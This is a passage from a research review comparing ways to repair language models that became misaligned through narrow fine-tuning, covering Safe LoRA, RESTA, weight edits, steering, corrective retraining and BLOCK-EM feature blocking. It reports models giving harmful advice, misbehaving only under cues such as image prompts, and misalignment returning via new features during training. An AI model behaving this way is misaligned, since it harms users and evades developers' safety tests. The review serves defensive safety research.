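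| Repair | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful responses | Llama-3.2-3B: retained gain | Gemma-3-4B: harmful responses | Gemma-3-4B: retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 100% | 48.9% | 100% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 78% | 4.0% | 108% |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 52.3% | 81% | 50.2% | 130% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | −76% | 6.5% | −163% |

With the same threshold, Safe LoRA repaired Gemma almost completely but failed to repair Llama, and it removed a fifth of Llama's gain. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the Llama models had responded well and a Gemma model had responded poorly. We therefore can't predict from the starting model's family whether the method will work.

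Safe Pruning LoRA removed most of the added harm in Ao and colleagues' four models but barely helped here. Ao and colleagues used 100 harmful examples, whereas this training set contained 1,000, and the models went through it three times. Deleting ten layers may be enough to repair light damage but not heavier damage.

RESTA again made the models safe but weakened the skill, and this time both models followed instructions worse than before fine-tuning. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used a strength of 0.5, the same value as Bhardwaj and colleagues. But the strength multiplies the safety vector, whose length depends on how the unsafe copy was trained. A developer who takes the strength from a paper but trains the unsafe copy differently may add a much larger correction than the paper used.

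These results show that the published settings for RESTA and Safe LoRA don't transfer, so a developer has to plan for the tests. The results don't prove that the methods are bad, because a careful developer would have tuned them.

### Random seeds

The damage from fine-tuning can vary with the random seed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, three open models became misaligned with one seed but not with the other. A repair that involves training can also vary between runs. Many comparisons, including the one by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, use only one seed, so readers can't tell whether a poor result comes from the method or from an unlucky run.

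*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026), a study of very small models, gives some idea of how large the variation can be. The researchers planted known faults in five models with 70 million to 500 million weights. They then measured how often each model completed a sentence with the right adjective, such as "hot" or "cold", but did not measure safety.

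The basic fault added a pattern along one direction to 64 columns in each of two feed-forward matrices. The repair estimated that direction using only the damaged model and projected it out of the suspect columns, much as ablation removes a direction from a weight matrix. An external language model inspected the damaged model and chose the settings, but a fixed script often did about as well.

In Pythia-70M, this repair restored accuracy to an average of 65.3% across five planted faults, close to the original 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Following the repair with 25 steps of LoRA training on 32 examples left the average at 65.3% but made the results much less consistent, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points. In one run, the model usually began with the right word and then repeated itself, so only 7 of 64 completions counted as correct. After 100 steps, the average across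 three faults was 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

### Repairing first and training afterwards

Bolla and colleagues also tested whether it helps to edit the weights before training on corrective examples. Besides planting faults, they damaged models by fine-tuning them in three harmful ways and by rounding their weights to three or four bits. The table gives average accuracy. All LoRA training in it ran for 25 steps. The top row covers five models and a combination of three planted faults, and the other rows cover four models. Both groups of models averaged 71.9% before they were damaged.

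| Source of damage | Damaged | Edit only | LoRA only | Edit, then LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 24.9% | 71.2% | 63.2% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | 34.9% | 35.5% | 74.6% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning at too high a learning rate | 60.2% | 60.8% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | 50.8% | 50.8% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Rounding the weights | 37.1% | 38.3% | 57.8% | 62.9% |

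Editing before applying LoRA helped greatly with the planted faults, which the researchers had built in a form their edits could remove. The edits did almost nothing to repair damage caused by fine-tuning, and LoRA did slightly worse after them than on its own. The paper is inconsistent about whether complete records exist for some of the Qwen2.5 results in these averages. Leaving out Qwen2.5 doesn't change the order of the last two columns for any of the three kinds of fine-tuning.

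These experiments are a reason to doubt that an edit based on guesswork will make corrective training more effective. They are weaker evidence against combining editing and corrective training in general, because the editor did not have the original weights. A developer who has the aligned starting model knows the whole update and could shrink it by interpolation before training on a small corrective dataset.

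The planted faults also showed that training around damage instead of removing it can make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text. In SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights, the two-matrix fault followed by LoRA raised perplexity on a set of technical sentences from 66 to 184 (higher is worse). When the edit was applied before LoRA, perplexity rose only to 68. Without the edit, LoRA training had left the fault in the weights and compensated for it on the task.

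### Retraining against steering in Gemma3-4B

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* directly compares corrective data with an activation repair on the same damaged model. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which handles images and text, on photographs of faces, each paired with a question that invited a racial stereotype and an answer that supplied one. They asked the model about 250 unrelated pictures. A second model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

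The average score was 1.37 before fine-tuning and 70.71 after. To repair the model, the researchers retrained it on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated domain, as if they did not know what the harmful data had been. They also tried steering at a single layer against the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and starting models.

| Repair | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
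| None | 70.71 |
| Retraining on safe examples | 40.79 |
| Steering at layer 20, strength 1.1 | 55.34 |
| Steering at layer 20, strength 1.7 | 50.36 |
| Steering at layer 25, strength 1.1 | 55.32 |
| Steering at layer 25, strength 1.7 | 69.09 |

Retraining removed 43% of the added misalignment, and the best steering edit removed 29%. Steering at layers 20 and 25 seemed to work about equally well at strength 1.1, but at 1.7 the repair improved at layer 20 and nearly disappeared at layer 25. The researchers think the stronger steering at layer 25 made the answers less coherent. A developer who tuned the strength at layer 20 and then moved the edit to layer 25 would have got almost no repair.

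Retraining did far worse here than in GPT-4o, where Wang and colleagues brought misalignment close to zero in 35 steps. Part of the gap comes from the measure, which uses the worst of three answers. Averaging them instead lowers the unrepaired model's score from 70.71 to 55.23. The judge's instructions also counted a misdescribed picture as misalignment. One answer from the damaged model, which described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture, scored 95. Some of the misalignment measured after the repairs may therefore be poor image description.

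The experiment covers one model and one simple way of finding a steering vector, so it doesn't settle which approach is better. It also doesn't show whether the repairs preserve useful skills, because the fine-tune had taught only stereotyping and the researchers did not test how either repair affected the model's other abilities.

### Prompts that resemble the harmful data

The same study shows that a developer who tests a misaligned model only with text could see no reason to repair it. A model fine-tuned with a small LoRA adapter of rank 8 scored only 1.19 on text questions but 39.12 on questions about pictures. The pictures were unrelated to the faces in the training data and shared only the format of an image with a question. That seems to have been enough to bring out the misalignment, much like the coding template in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

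The researchers tested both repairs on pictures, so the scores include any effect of the format. They did not test the repairs on faces, where the taught behaviour should be strongest.

Tests of weight repairs usually use prompts that are less like the training data. Both *SafeMERGE* and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues measured safety with plain harmful requests, which can't reveal misbehaviour on innocent prompts. Soligo and colleagues tested ablation with open-ended questions. Zhou and Rodolà came closest to the right test by setting the standard questions in a hospital or a bank, where misalignment faded more slowly.

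Tests with a coding prompt showed that corrective training leaves some conditional misalignment behind. The comparison with interpolation, safety vectors and ablation is incomplete without the same test on the same models. Interpolation might remove more of this misalignment because it shrinks every part of the update, including tendencies tied to a cue, whereas corrective chat examples do little to change those tendencies. Ablation acts on every prompt, but a developer who finds the direction using ordinary questions may miss a different direction that only a cue activates. The experiment would be simple to run on an open model such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which Dubiński and colleagues have already damaged and retrained.

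### Blocking misaligned features during training

The best evidence on how continued training affects a safeguard comes from a method that prevents damage. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice. They then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to look for features whose activity had changed. They kept 20 features for which pushing the activity one way could make the original model misaligned and pushing it the other way could repair the misaligned fine-tuned model.

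They then fine-tuned a fresh copy with a penalty on those features:

loss = task loss + λ · Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

zₖ is the activity of feature k in the model during training, and zₖ⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. If a feature's activity rises from 2 in the original to 5, the penalty is 9, but if it falls to 1, the penalty is zero. For features that become weaker in misaligned models, the difference has the opposite sign. The constant λ sets how much weight the penalty has relative to the task.

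With ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21%. A λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 worked better, reducing misaligned answers to 3% with hardly any loss of coherence.

The 20 features from the financial experiment also worked for other kinds of bad training data. A λ of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of data and two seeds, and stronger settings reduced it by about 95%. Repeating the whole procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-7B also produced substantial reductions. Blocking 20 random features instead had no effect. The test contained only 29 prompts, so small differences between settings mean little.

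The blocked models still gave bad advice in their own field almost as often as before, with a relative decrease of about 4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu treat this as retained skill, because it shows that the penalty did not just stop the model from learning. But if that field is finance, a user who asks the model about money is still almost as likely to get harmful advice.

They also compared blocking with steering an ordinary fine-tuned model after training. They tried two kinds of steering vector and reported the better one. Blocking reduced misalignment more for the same amount of retained task behaviour, which is some evidence that prevention works better than an activation repair. As with any baseline, steering might have done better with more tuning.

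### When training continues

All these results came from one pass over the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations for this.

Later layers might have learned to work around the block, but this can't be necessary for misalignment to return, because it also returned when the researchers froze every layer above layer 20. The autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations well, which makes it seem less likely that the 20 features changed their meaning during training, but doesn't rule it out.

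The remaining explanation, that the model had begun to use other features, has the most support. The researchers searched the same layer again and found more features that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training. When the researchers replaced the model's layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated token, the misalignment disappeared. This suggests a signal at or before layer 20 that the 20 blocked features did not fully cover.

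In these experiments, the bad examples pushed the model toward misalignment at every training step while the penalty pushed against them. A repaired model that nobody trains again is under no such pressure, so the results do not show that it will drift back by itself. They also do not show that harmless fine-tuning would revive the misalignment, because every training set consisted of bad advice or vulnerable code. The extra features may have become important only because the penalty blocked the easier route, so an ordinary fine-tuned model might not rely on them.

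The results matter most to a developer who repairs a model by ablating a fixed set of directions and then trains it on new data that contain bad examples. Training could restore the misbehaviour through other directions, even while the ablation is on. A weight edit offers less protection, because further training can change the edited weights. Rao and colleagues found that corrective training has the same weakness. A developer who relies on ablation therefore has to search for the directions again after each new fine-tune.
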